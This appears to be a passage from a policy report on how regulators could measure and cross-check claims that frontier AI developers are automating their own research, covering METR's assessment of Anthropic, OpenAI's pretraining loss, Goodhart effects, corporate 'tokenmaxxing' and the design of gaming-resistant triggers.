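*L* is serial labour uplift, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments, as a multiple of what the developer would otherwise have had. The final third is progress from larger training runs. With no extra computing power, a fourfold labour uplift gives about 1.75 times the usual progress. Doubling progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. That takes a labour uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3.

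Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Basis | Uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula, labour exponent 0.7 | 3.7x |
| Greenblatt's formula, labour exponent 0.55 | 5.3x |
| AI Futures Project model, as Greenblatt understands it | About 8x |
| Cotra | About 10x |
| Greenblatt's formula, labour exponent 0.3 | 21x |
| Anthropic, April 2026, if its survey measured serial labour uplift | About 40x |

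Cotra's starting point is close to Greenblatt's. Her highest estimate of the speedup needed in algorithms is threefold, which is what his method would give if algorithms accounted for half of all progress instead of two thirds.

Much of the difference between their results arises because she allows for easy ideas running out, which Greenblatt deliberately does not. His 5.3x is the uplift that would double progress at a given moment, while her tenfold estimate is for a company that has already been moving faster for several months.

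Anthropic's April estimate, ten times the 4x figure from its own survey, is much harder to reconcile with either. Readers should therefore ask which conversion a developer uses and whether its last report used the same one.

### Compute, staff and spending

Internal inference compute is the computing power a developer's own staff and agents use when they run finished models. It should grow as AI does more of the research. If a developer reported that AI now leads a quarter of its research, but its internal inference compute had hardly changed, the claim would be hard to believe. Rapid growth in this compute would cast similar doubt on a report that AI does little of the research.

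Total internal use can mislead, though, because developers also use models to generate training data. Suppose internal use rises from 10 units of computing, all for research assistance, to 100, of which 70 generate training data. Research assistance has grown threefold, not tenfold. If newer models also need only half as much computing per task, AI is doing about six times as many tasks. Some of those tasks may be an agent's repeated attempts after failures, so the log doesn't show how much useful work AI did.

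Experiment compute is the compute researchers use to try out ideas before a final training run. A large uplift should lead them to run more experiments. Brinsa reports that this happened at Anthropic, where a researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. If a developer claims a large uplift but its researchers are running no more experiments than before, a regulator should ask what they did with the time they saved. They may have been running fewer, better-designed experiments, or waiting for chips.

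Experiment compute also affects progress directly. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling it raises overall progress by about 24% without any help from AI. If a developer with a fourfold uplift gave half of its experiment compute to paying customers, the loss would limit its progress to about 1.4 times the usual pace. Someone who judged the developer only by its models would conclude that it had exaggerated the uplift.

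Headcount and hiring records help show whether a developer is crediting AI with work done by new staff. They can also be used to estimate the most that hiring could have contributed. Doubling the number of researchers is worth less than doubling their speed, so by Greenblatt's formula it would speed up progress by at most 31%. To make progress 1.9 times as fast through hiring alone, a company would need at least 4.7 times the researchers it would otherwise have had. But a company might also speed up progress by hiring a few exceptional people or moving its best staff to the most important problem, and neither would change headcount much. A hiring freeze is also weak evidence of automation, because the company may be short of money.

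The capital share of spending is the share of the research budget that goes to computing power instead of staff. Chan and colleagues include a version of it among their fourteen metrics. A company that spends $2 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff has a capital share of 67%. If it replaces $300 million of staff with $100 million of computing for agents, the share rises to 75%. The share would also rise to 75% if the company kept all its staff and spent another $1 billion on a bigger training run. A regulator could tell these cases apart by asking for the cost of research agents separately from the cost of training.

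### Benchmark trends and pretraining loss

If a developer's research has accelerated, its models' benchmark scores should be rising faster. The most common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of 37 benchmarks, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He called an upward curve in such results the clearest signal of an acceleration. He also checked compute prices, which no developer controls alone. Rapidly improving algorithms make each chip more useful, so prices should rise if the supply of chips doesn't keep up. Todd found that prices might be rising in this way. This check is weak, though, because growing demand from customers would have the same effect.

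Benchmarks are better at showing that progress has sped up than at showing why. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time developers started training reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Few people think coding agents were good enough then to have caused the speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, again because of reasoning models. The pace of progress can therefore nearly double without much research automation.

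An index can also miss progress in automating research. Mowshowitz points out that one of Anthropic's internal models scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the company's version of the index, which he equates to about a month of progress. The same model did far better on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic had not trained it in a wide range of skills because it was meant only for internal use. A developer could therefore have an excellent automated researcher that barely changed its benchmark trend.

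Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on a list of tasks that models may eventually master. According to Kaplan, it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it misses gains made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference.

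### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR used several of these checks together in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent over eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

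The main published evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the way METR combined the benchmarks. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 could still be right.

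The result also depends on whether Anthropic's progress jumped once or sped up permanently. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds a single jump of 10. The year's total is 25 points, which looks like a 1.7-fold acceleration even though the underlying pace has not changed. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's public models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump much less plausible.

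A jump may still explain part of the increase. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted well. The difference matters for a trigger set at a doubling, because the jump would soon drop out of the trend, leaving only the 1.63-fold growth.

METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives two of METR's reasons why its estimate might be too high. Anthropic's models may have become overfitted to the benchmarks, or the company's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. METR also listed reasons the true acceleration might be higher.

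### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. It had no decisive evidence for this, and one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

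The most serious rival explanation is that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than its competitors. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused an additional doubling, the industry's best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have sped up only once.

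This explains well how the acceleration began, and it is consistent with METR's view of late 2025. It less clearly explains why progress was still fast a year later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that some of the recent speedup came from progress getting easier, as with reinforcement learning, but still thinks most of it may have come from AI adding to research labour. Figures for each stage of training would help settle the question, since a new reinforcement learning method should not speed up pretraining. METR saw data on both stages but could not publish an acceleration figure for either.

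Even the 80% estimate can lead to different figures for AI's effect. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, AI added 0.8 to the old pace of 1, giving 1.8. But the other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2, so AI multiplied that pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also arrive at 1.7. They were surprised by a figure this high because their model's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, put its chance below 4%.

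The Slack polls are harder to fit with these figures. On average, staff said that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. If that were serial labour uplift, Greenblatt's formula would predict progress of about 2.9 times the usual pace, well above 1.7 or 1.8. There are several innocent explanations for the mismatch:

- Staff gave their answers little thought, and Lifland and colleagues warn that such self-reports may be too high.
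- They rated their speed at their own current work, which can include tasks they would never have done without AI.
- The polls were about October, while the benchmark estimate covers a whole year, most of it with weaker AI.
- Greenblatt's formula ignores the extra effort needed as easy ideas run out.

Together these are more than enough to explain the gap, so it is poor evidence of misreporting. But Cotra thought the polls lined up surprisingly well with METR's finding. With Greenblatt's low exponent of 0.3, a twelvefold uplift multiplies progress by about 1.7, which would also count as a match. The same poll can therefore support or contradict METR's estimate, depending on an untested conversion.

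### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. It had measured every model on the same text, taken from its own codebase and held out of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that publishing the losses gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

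In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between at each step. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year afterward.

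A sevenfold change in loss does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an innocent explanation based only on public information. OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The later drop in loss could come from fixing the pretraining problem, applying two years of ordinary human research and using computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw does not insist that this happened but thinks other explanations need to improve on it.

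If gw is right, the baseline is the problem. For example, if OpenAI's loss had normally fallen by 0.06 a year, the recent rate would be 2.6 times normal instead of seven times. The choice of text could also matter, because a model trained on more code like OpenAI's own would do better on this test without improving as much at everything else.

Other measures did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices, including the ECI, stayed on trend for OpenAI. In a short note on 5 December, METR suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, so a better raw model might not score proportionally higher. For now, someone could cite the loss to argue that OpenAI's progress had taken off, or the indices to argue that it hadn't.

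### What cross-checks miss

Nearly all of the data in these checks comes from the developer under examination. OpenAI computed its own losses on its own code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. METR relied on Anthropic's records and on interviews with its staff. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR's benchmark finding has some outside support because, as nostalgebraist notes, Anthropic's acceleration is visible in the independent ECI without any internal data. No similar outside measure exists for how much of that acceleration is due to AI.

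Figures from one company can also agree because they share a source. A developer might calculate its code share, its automation index and its internal AI use from the same activity logs. If those logs left out one popular coding tool, all three would be too low, and a reader comparing them would wrongly conclude that they confirmed each other. Salary records or electricity bills would be a better check, because an error in the logs would not affect them.

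It is also hard to separate causes that change at the same time. Suppose a developer's progress is 1.9 times its earlier pace. Greenblatt's formula allows many explanations, including these:

| Experiment compute, relative to trend | Number of researchers, relative to trend | Labour uplift from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 4.7x |
| Doubled | Unchanged | 2.7x |
| Doubled | Up by half | 1.8x |

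The last row treats extra researchers as worth as much as extra speed, so the true uplift in that case would be somewhat higher. Without good records of compute and staffing, a developer could honestly prefer any of the three explanations. A developer that wanted a high figure could credit AI with the whole speedup, and one close to a trigger could emphasise its hiring.

A developer could better separate the causes by staggering access to a new internal model. If it gave the model to randomly chosen teams a month before the rest, all the teams would still share the company's chips, hiring and training methods, so any difference in how quickly they finished comparable experiments would be mostly due to the model. The comparison might slightly overstate the benefit if the early teams crowded the others out of the queue for computing power. It would also measure the speed of experiments rather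 than the value of the ideas behind them.

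## Foreseeing how a target changes the work it measures

Cross-checks are most reliable when people work as they would if nobody were measuring them. Once a figure affects their rewards or penalties, they may change what they do, and the figure becomes a poorer guide to the research it measures. This is the Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when officials use them for control.

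### Four ways a measure drifts from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms: selection on noise, extreme values, mistaken causation and deliberate gaming.

Selection on noise happens because every measure contains some error, so the highest scores tend to be ones that error has inflated. Suppose a developer surveys its research teams, and no team exaggerates. Their true uplifts average 2x with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the survey's errors have the same standard deviation. A team that reports 3.5x will on average have a true uplift of 2.75x. If the developer copies that team's methods everywhere, the gains will probably be smaller than the reported figure.

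Errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous do more damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough, a higher score can go with a lower true value among the top scores. Code counts may be prone to this, because a single machine-generated file can add a million lines and put the engineer who imported it at the top of a ranking by merged lines.

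A relationship that holds at ordinary values of a metric can also fail at extreme ones. Suppose a developer's reviewers can check 100,000 lines of code a week. Raising weekly merged code from 50,000 lines to 100,000 doubles the checked code, but going from 100,000 to 200,000 adds only unchecked code. A manager who learned in the lower range that more code meant more research would be wrong to assume the same in the higher range.

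A manager who sees that heavy AI users achieve more may wrongly assume that AI is the cause and order everyone else to use more of it. Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* describes a two-year study of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, at a large IT organisation. The developers who used Copilot had been more active than their colleagues before it arrived. If energetic people both adopt AI and write more code, a quota for AI use will raise use by more than it raises output.

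Deliberate gaming requires people who know the measure and act to move it. Sometimes the reward itself creates the behaviour, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where officials paid for dead cobras and people bred snakes to collect the money. A trigger would have a cobra effect if it led a developer to invent unnecessary approval steps.

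*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the category for deliberate gaming is too broad and that selection on noise isn't what Goodhart's law was about. The second objection is fair, since the noise exists before anyone sets a target. But the wider list helps someone judging a figure, because the first three mechanisms can mislead readers even if everyone at the company is honest.

### When only one task counts

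Targets can also harm work that nobody measures. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure well. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test results, which critics said would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the main version of the model, the burden on a worker depends only on total effort, so rewarding one task draws effort away from the others. They showed that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure one task well.

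Suppose a researcher divides the week between merging code and checking results. Each hour of merging produces two merged changes. The value of the research is the square root of the product of merging hours and checking hours, so neither task is worth anything without the other.

| Pay | Hours merging | Hours checking | Changes merged | Value of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
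| Small bonus per merge | 30 | 10 | 60 | 17.3 |
| Large bonus per merge | 36 | 4 | 72 | 12 |
| Large bonus, with overtime | 46 | 4 | 92 | 13.6 |

On a fixed salary, the researcher gains nothing by favouring either task and may as well follow the split the company prefers. With the large bonus and overtime, merges rise by 130% while the value of the research falls by about a third. The table is based on the assumption that professional pride keeps the researcher doing some checking. If the researcher cared only about pay and effort, even a tiny bonus would lead them to spend every hour on merging.

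AI agents strengthen the incentive to merge work rather than check it. At $50 per merge, a researcher who merges twice an hour earns $100 for that hour. If agents raise the rate to sixteen merges an hour, the researcher earns $800, while an hour of checking still earns nothing extra. LeadDev's *The 8 software engineering metrics AI broke* (2026) argues that gaming a metric used to require deliberate effort but is now a side effect of normal tool use.

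A company can face the same incentive if investors see its code figures but not how carefully it checks its results. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could reward some engineers for output and pay a separate team a fixed salary to check results. That would protect the checkers' time, but they could still receive more work than they can handle.

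### What happened when companies counted AI use

By 2026 several large technology companies were tracking how many tokens their staff used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and "tokenmaxxing" is the practice of using as many as possible.

Amazon's Kirorank leaderboard scored staff on their activity on the company's AI development platform. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, cites a Financial Times report that some employees ran AI on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon had told staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching it. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough.

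Amazon shut the leaderboard down in May. According to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, a senior vice-president told staff that the leaderboard had pushed up costs, and the company said the tool had never been approved. Amazon still wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, but it adopted a new measure, "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code.

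In an October memo to Amazon's engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) called token and code counts "deeply flawed" but wrote that they still correlated well with results. If they did, gaming had weakened these measures without making them useless. Amazon gave no numbers to support the claimed correlation, and it sells AI tools. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the memo also asked managers to compare their heaviest and lightest AI users and find out whether the heavy users' output had grown to match their AI use.

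A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics that tracked token use by more than 85,000 staff. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that these staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for 281 billion, about 400 times the average. Some staff left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported on it.

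Gergely interviewed staff at several of these companies for *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Meta engineers described massive waste, and one linked some outages to careless AI-generated code. A Microsoft engineer admitted asking AI questions that the documentation already answered and having it prototype features that nobody intended to build. The engineer did this to avoid appearing to use too little AI.

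Salesforce showed its developers the minimum they were expected to spend on AI tools, about $170 in total, and let them look up what colleagues spent. Many aimed to spend slightly more than the average. If everyone aims for 10% above the average, spending rises with no natural limit and doubles in a little over seven rounds.

Shopify had better results with a similar leaderboard. Its head of engineering asked the top spenders what they were using AI for, which would probably have exposed anyone wasting tokens. The company also suspended a person's access when their spending spiked, until they confirmed the spike was deliberate. Even so, its chief executive complained in September about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review.

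Most of this evidence comes from a few anonymous employees. It shows that people gamed token counts, but not what share of tokens they wasted. Much of the work was also product engineering rather than AI research.

Some targets were closer to research automation figures. People Matters reports that Meta's Scalable Machine Learning division, which builds AI infrastructure, set targets of 50% to 80% AI-assisted coding. In another division, Meta expected 65% of engineers to write more than three quarters of their code with AI. According to Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI*, a manager in the machine learning division wrote that "we are not tracking this via metrics". Staff there may therefore have had little reason to game the target. But when a company tells engineers to use AI, a rise in the share of code written with it doesn't prove that they find it useful.

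*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting staff use of AI. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) attributes the change to costs that rose without a similar rise in productivity. Token use at such companies could therefore rise and fall without any change in what AI can do. Anyone who checks an automation claim against internal compute should ask when the company introduced its targets and caps. According to Munis, OpenAI also has a staff leaderboard, so the problem could affect data from a frontier developer.

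### Making research look more automated

Staff at these companies mostly wanted to impress their managers. A developer could use similar methods to change a published figure, but there is no public evidence that a frontier developer has done so.

Staff can raise AI's share of tickets (recorded pieces of work) by splitting the ones that AI leads, just as a finer task list can raise an automation index. Third Bit notes that developers already split tickets and make smaller commits (saved sets of changes) when managers count them. If this is happening, AI-led tickets should shrink while human-led ones stay the same size. Splitting takes little time, and smaller changes can be easier to review. But it could make research less safe if each reviewer approves a harmless-looking fragment and nobody examines the whole.

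Generating low-value code does more harm. Third Bit cites an analysis of over 300,000 AI-written commits, in which more than 15% introduced at least one quality problem and nearly a quarter of the problems persisted. At those rates, 10,000 unnecessary commits would leave roughly 350 lasting problems. Reviewers would also have less time for useful code. An auditor could look for code that no program runs, or compare how much AI-written and human-written code survives after three months. Some unused or short-lived code will not be a sign of gaming, since researchers often discard code after a failed experiment.

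Routing trivial work through agents raises token use and may raise autonomy ratings. It is visible in the prompts, and Gergely reports that throwaway work was "painfully clear" to anyone at Meta who read them. A rise in tokens per completed task is another sign, although harder tasks would also cause one. The main harm is lost efficiency. The Microsoft engineer said that asking AI was ten times slower than looking up the answer, and a developer that runs pointless agents has less computing power for experiments. The safety risk is usually small, unless staff give the agents otherwise unnecessary access to sensitive systems.

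### Making research look less automated

A developer that wants to stay below a trigger could require a person to approve each piece of AI work without expecting a real review. Tasks that would have counted as "autonomous" could then count as ones that AI "leads". LeadDev describes a version of this problem that involves no deception, in which people approve AI code without fully understanding it and nobody can later tell who was responsible for a failure. Approval without real review can be less safe than no approval, because colleagues may assume that someone has checked the work.

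The approval records would show decisions made within seconds and almost no rejections. If reviewers elsewhere in the company reject 8% of AI changes, a careful reviewer with similar work would have about a 1.5% chance of approving 50 in a row. A careful reviewer could still approve a long run of changes if they were unusually simple.

Moving work to an affiliate, such as a subsidiary or joint venture, can also lower the figure if the reporting rule covers only the parent company. Suppose AI leads 400 of a developer's 1,000 research tasks. If the developer moves 300 of the AI-led tasks to an affiliate, its own share falls from 40% to 14% (100 of 700). Contracts, staff transfers and shared computing bills would reveal the move, as would improvements to the parent's models that can't be traced to its own research records.

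Moving research to an affiliate would probably slow it, since the two companies would have to coordinate. It could also make the research less safe by putting powerful models and agents outside the parent company's security and monitoring. If the affiliate used the same controls as the parent, the main harm would be a less accurate reported figure. Companies also set up affiliates for ordinary commercial reasons, so the timing and the reporting rule matter more than the corporate structure.

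Relabelling research as product work is reporting manipulation if only the label changes. It becomes real manipulation if the developer also moves the project into a product team with different managers and rules. The boundary between research and product work is often unclear, because a team that improves a coding agent for customers may also be building the tool that automates the company's research. It would be suspicious if the same people continued the same experiments under a new budget code, especially if the company still claimed a research tax credit for that work. A new label alone barely reduces efficiency, but it makes research less safe if product work gets lighter oversight.

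A developer could raise one figure while lowering another. If it generated a lot of unnecessary code and had people approve every change without reading it, its code share would rise and its autonomy rating would fall.

### Whether gaming can be harmless

Some gaming does little damage to the work, and a crude target can have benefits. Roytburg quotes Gil Luria, an analyst who criticised Amazon's incentives but also argued that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. Shopify's leaderboard encouraged developers to try new tools early on, and some people trying to raise their token counts probably learned something useful. But even harmless gaming makes the figure less informative, because a regulator who saw AI use triple couldn't tell how much of the rise came from gaming.

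A target that pushes developers towards more human review is a harder case, because the change may be what the regulator wants. If a developer stays below an autonomy trigger by having people properly check its agents' work, it hasn't misled anyone. Its research really is less autonomous, and probably safer.

Real and nominal review can produce the same figure. Suppose agents complete 1,000 tasks a week, 30 of which contain serious faults. Reviewers who spend 20 minutes on each task need about 333 hours, about eight people's working week, and might catch 18 of the faults. Reviewers who spend ten seconds on each need less than three hours and might catch one. In both cases, a rater who sees only that a person approved each task could move all 1,000 out of the "autonomous" category.

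Real review also takes time from other work. Third Bit cites a study in which experienced developers' own productivity fell by 19% as AI-generated code added 6.5% to their review load. If the eight reviewers would otherwise have been checking experimental results, the developer may catch more coding errors but miss more scientific ones. Whether that makes the research safer depends on which errors are more dangerous, which a count of approvals doesn't measure.

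## Choosing metrics and triggers that are harder to game

A rule that only counts approvals treats a ten-second review the same as a twenty-minute one. Someone writing a better rule has to define the metric, decide which other metrics must be reported with it, set the thresholds that trigger duties, and decide who sees the results. Each choice prevents some kinds of gaming and makes others more attractive.

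### Fixing definitions in advance

Selective scoping is easiest when a developer can choose the scope after seeing the results. A rule should therefore fix the unit, scope, baseline and treatment of mixed authorship before the reporting period begins. Keeping to one convention matters more than finding the best one. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that different conventions for timing the human comparison could change the result by a factor of more than 1.25, and considered consistency most important. A factor of 1.25 would turn an acceleration of 1.9 into about 1.5 or 2.4.

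For code, the rule can avoid arguments about authorship by requiring four counts of merged lines: unedited AI lines, AI lines that people edited, lines people wrote themselves, and machine-generated files. Readers can calculate whichever share they need. Trivial edits would move lines from the first count to the second without reducing the combined AI total. Developers would need software to label the lines, and Chan and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has proposed a standard for this.

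The scope should include unreleased models. Including them raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Brinsa points out that dating each model from the day most employees got access to it puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Using that date would also stop a developer from changing its trend by delaying a launch. The rule could borrow its definition of research from tax law, since Chan and colleagues expect standard tax definitions to make companies' R&D spending easier to compare. A developer that relabelled research as product work might then have to give up tax relief on it.

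The baseline needs fixed dates. An earlier wording of Anthropic's trigger, which Chan and colleagues quote, referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". That leaves less to interpret than "fastest rate of extended progress". But a company founded in 2025 has no record for those years, and one that progressed slowly in them would appear to be progressing fast for a long time afterwards.

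When a definition or method changes, the developer should also recalculate its old figures. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. Suppose a correction lowers an old model's horizon from 60 minutes to 57 and a new model's from 240 to 192. Growth between the two falls from 4x to 3.4x, but a developer that corrected only the new figure would report 3.2x. Recalculating the old figures exposes this kind of error, as well as any change of definition that happens to help the developer. To do this, the developer must keep old records and rerun old analyses.

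Fixed definitions make reporting manipulation harder, so a developer that still wants a different number may turn to real manipulation. Fixed definitions also give developers a reason to lobby over the wording, and each developer will know better than the regulator which baseline suits it. Before choosing a definition, the regulator could ask every developer to calculate its past figures under each proposed one.

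### Pairing figures that move in opposite directions

If a rule relies on one figure, a developer only has to distort that figure. The rule can make this harder by requiring a second measure that the same distortion would move in a direction the developer doesn't want.

| Figure | Way to distort it | Companion measure | Effect on the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code share | Generate code nobody needs | Share of AI-written lines still in use after three months | Falls |
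| Share of tasks AI does autonomously | Add nominal approvals | Faults that get past human review | Rises |
| Computing used by research agents | Relabel it as training | Training compute, which may have its own legal threshold | Rises |

For example, suppose agents complete 1,000 tasks and make a serious fault in 3% of them. People properly review 400 of the tasks and catch 60% of the faults, so about five faults get through, or 1.2% of the reviewed tasks. Nobody reviews the other 600. If staff click "approve" on those 600 without reviewing them, the reported autonomous share falls from 60% to zero, but the fault rate in supposedly reviewed work rises from 1.2% to 2.3%.

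Chan and colleagues propose a measure of this kind, which sorts defects in AI output by the level of human review. They rate its feasibility as low to moderate, partly because reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper. A developer could still record fewer defects, but it would then have to distort two sets of records instead of one, and more of its staff would probably know.

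Code share also needs to be paired with an outcome measure, because AI makes low-value code easy to produce, as noted in a discussion on the Redwood Research blog. If code share rises for a year while progress acceleration stays flat, the extra code may have little value. Similarly, Chan and colleagues suggest comparing how much computing a company's own agents and its customers use, to separate automation from ordinary growth. Anthropic published a broader set of measures in September, covering how much research AI does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power.

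A larger set of metrics takes more work to collect and gives a developer more figures to choose from for its press release. The rule can limit that choice by requiring the same figures in the same order every time.

Each figure should also come with a range and the methods behind it. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalysed METR's early 2025 trial of AI coding tools on the assumption that effects vary as much between settings as they do in medical and economic trials. Repeated trials could then plausibly give results from −55% to +193%, so the original result was compatible with both large speedups and large slowdowns. A developer that chose its own methods could drop one that gave an inconvenient result, or add far-fetched ones until the range was too wide to be useful. The regulator should list the methods in advance and ask for the result of each.

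### Five kinds of trigger

METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, shows how much depends on the trigger's design. Suppose a regulator can impose three duties on a developer: to keep detailed logs of its agents' work, to pay for an outside review of its risk report, and to adopt full safeguards, which include holding back new models until the regulator accepts that they are safe.

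| Design | Invented rule | Duties at 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Single sharp threshold | All three duties when the central estimate reaches 2.0 | None |
| Graduated duties | Logs at 1.5, review at 1.75, full safeguards at 2.0 | Logs and review |
| Upper end of the estimate | All three when the top of the interval reaches 2.0 | All three |
| Any one of several indicators | All three when acceleration reaches 2.0, AI leads 25% of research, or either of two other indicators passes its limit | All three, if AI leads 26% of research as at Anthropic in August |
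| Duties whatever the figure | Logs and review for every large developer | Logs and review |

**A single sharp threshold** is simple to apply and prevents arguments about how much a near miss should count. But it encourages bunching just below the threshold, because a tiny change in the figure removes every duty. It also ignores uncertainty. If the interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is 2.0 or higher. A rule based on the central estimate in effect applies only when a crossing is more likely than not.

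**Graduated duties** reduce the reward for each distortion. In the earlier model of a developer's incentives, the developer lowered its preferred report by up to 0.3 to avoid duties costing $45 million. Splitting the duties into three steps of $15 million reduces that to about 0.17. However, the developer then has three thresholds to stay below, so distortions would be smaller but more common. With very many small steps, the rule would resemble the bank capital rules, under which almost any reduction in reported risk saved money.

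**A trigger on the upper end** of the uncertainty interval stops a developer from benefiting from vague measurement. With the same relative uncertainty, Anthropic would need a central estimate below about 1.36 to avoid the duties. It could also avoid them by measuring more precisely, which would be useful to everyone. But it might narrow the interval by leaving out sources of error, so the rule has to specify which sources the interval includes.

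**A trigger on any one of several indicators** is difficult to avoid, because the developer has to keep every indicator below its limit. It also produces more false alarms. Suppose each of four indicators passes its limit 60% of the time when a developer has really crossed the trigger and 10% of the time when it hasn't. If their errors are independent, the options compare as follows:

| Rule | Real crossings caught | False alarms |
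|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of four | 97% | 34% |
| Any two of four | 82% | 5% |

Requiring two of the four indicators to pass their limits is better on both counts than relying on one. The advantage shrinks if the indicators come from the same logs and go wrong together. Developers would also have a reason to lobby for indicators that rarely pass their limits.

**Duties that apply regardless of a metric's value** give developers no reason to distort it. Chan and colleagues cite the example of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires every large frontier developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. Such duties burden developers with little automation as well as those with a lot. Companies may also try to stay below the size limit that defines "large", or comply with a description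 too vague to be useful.

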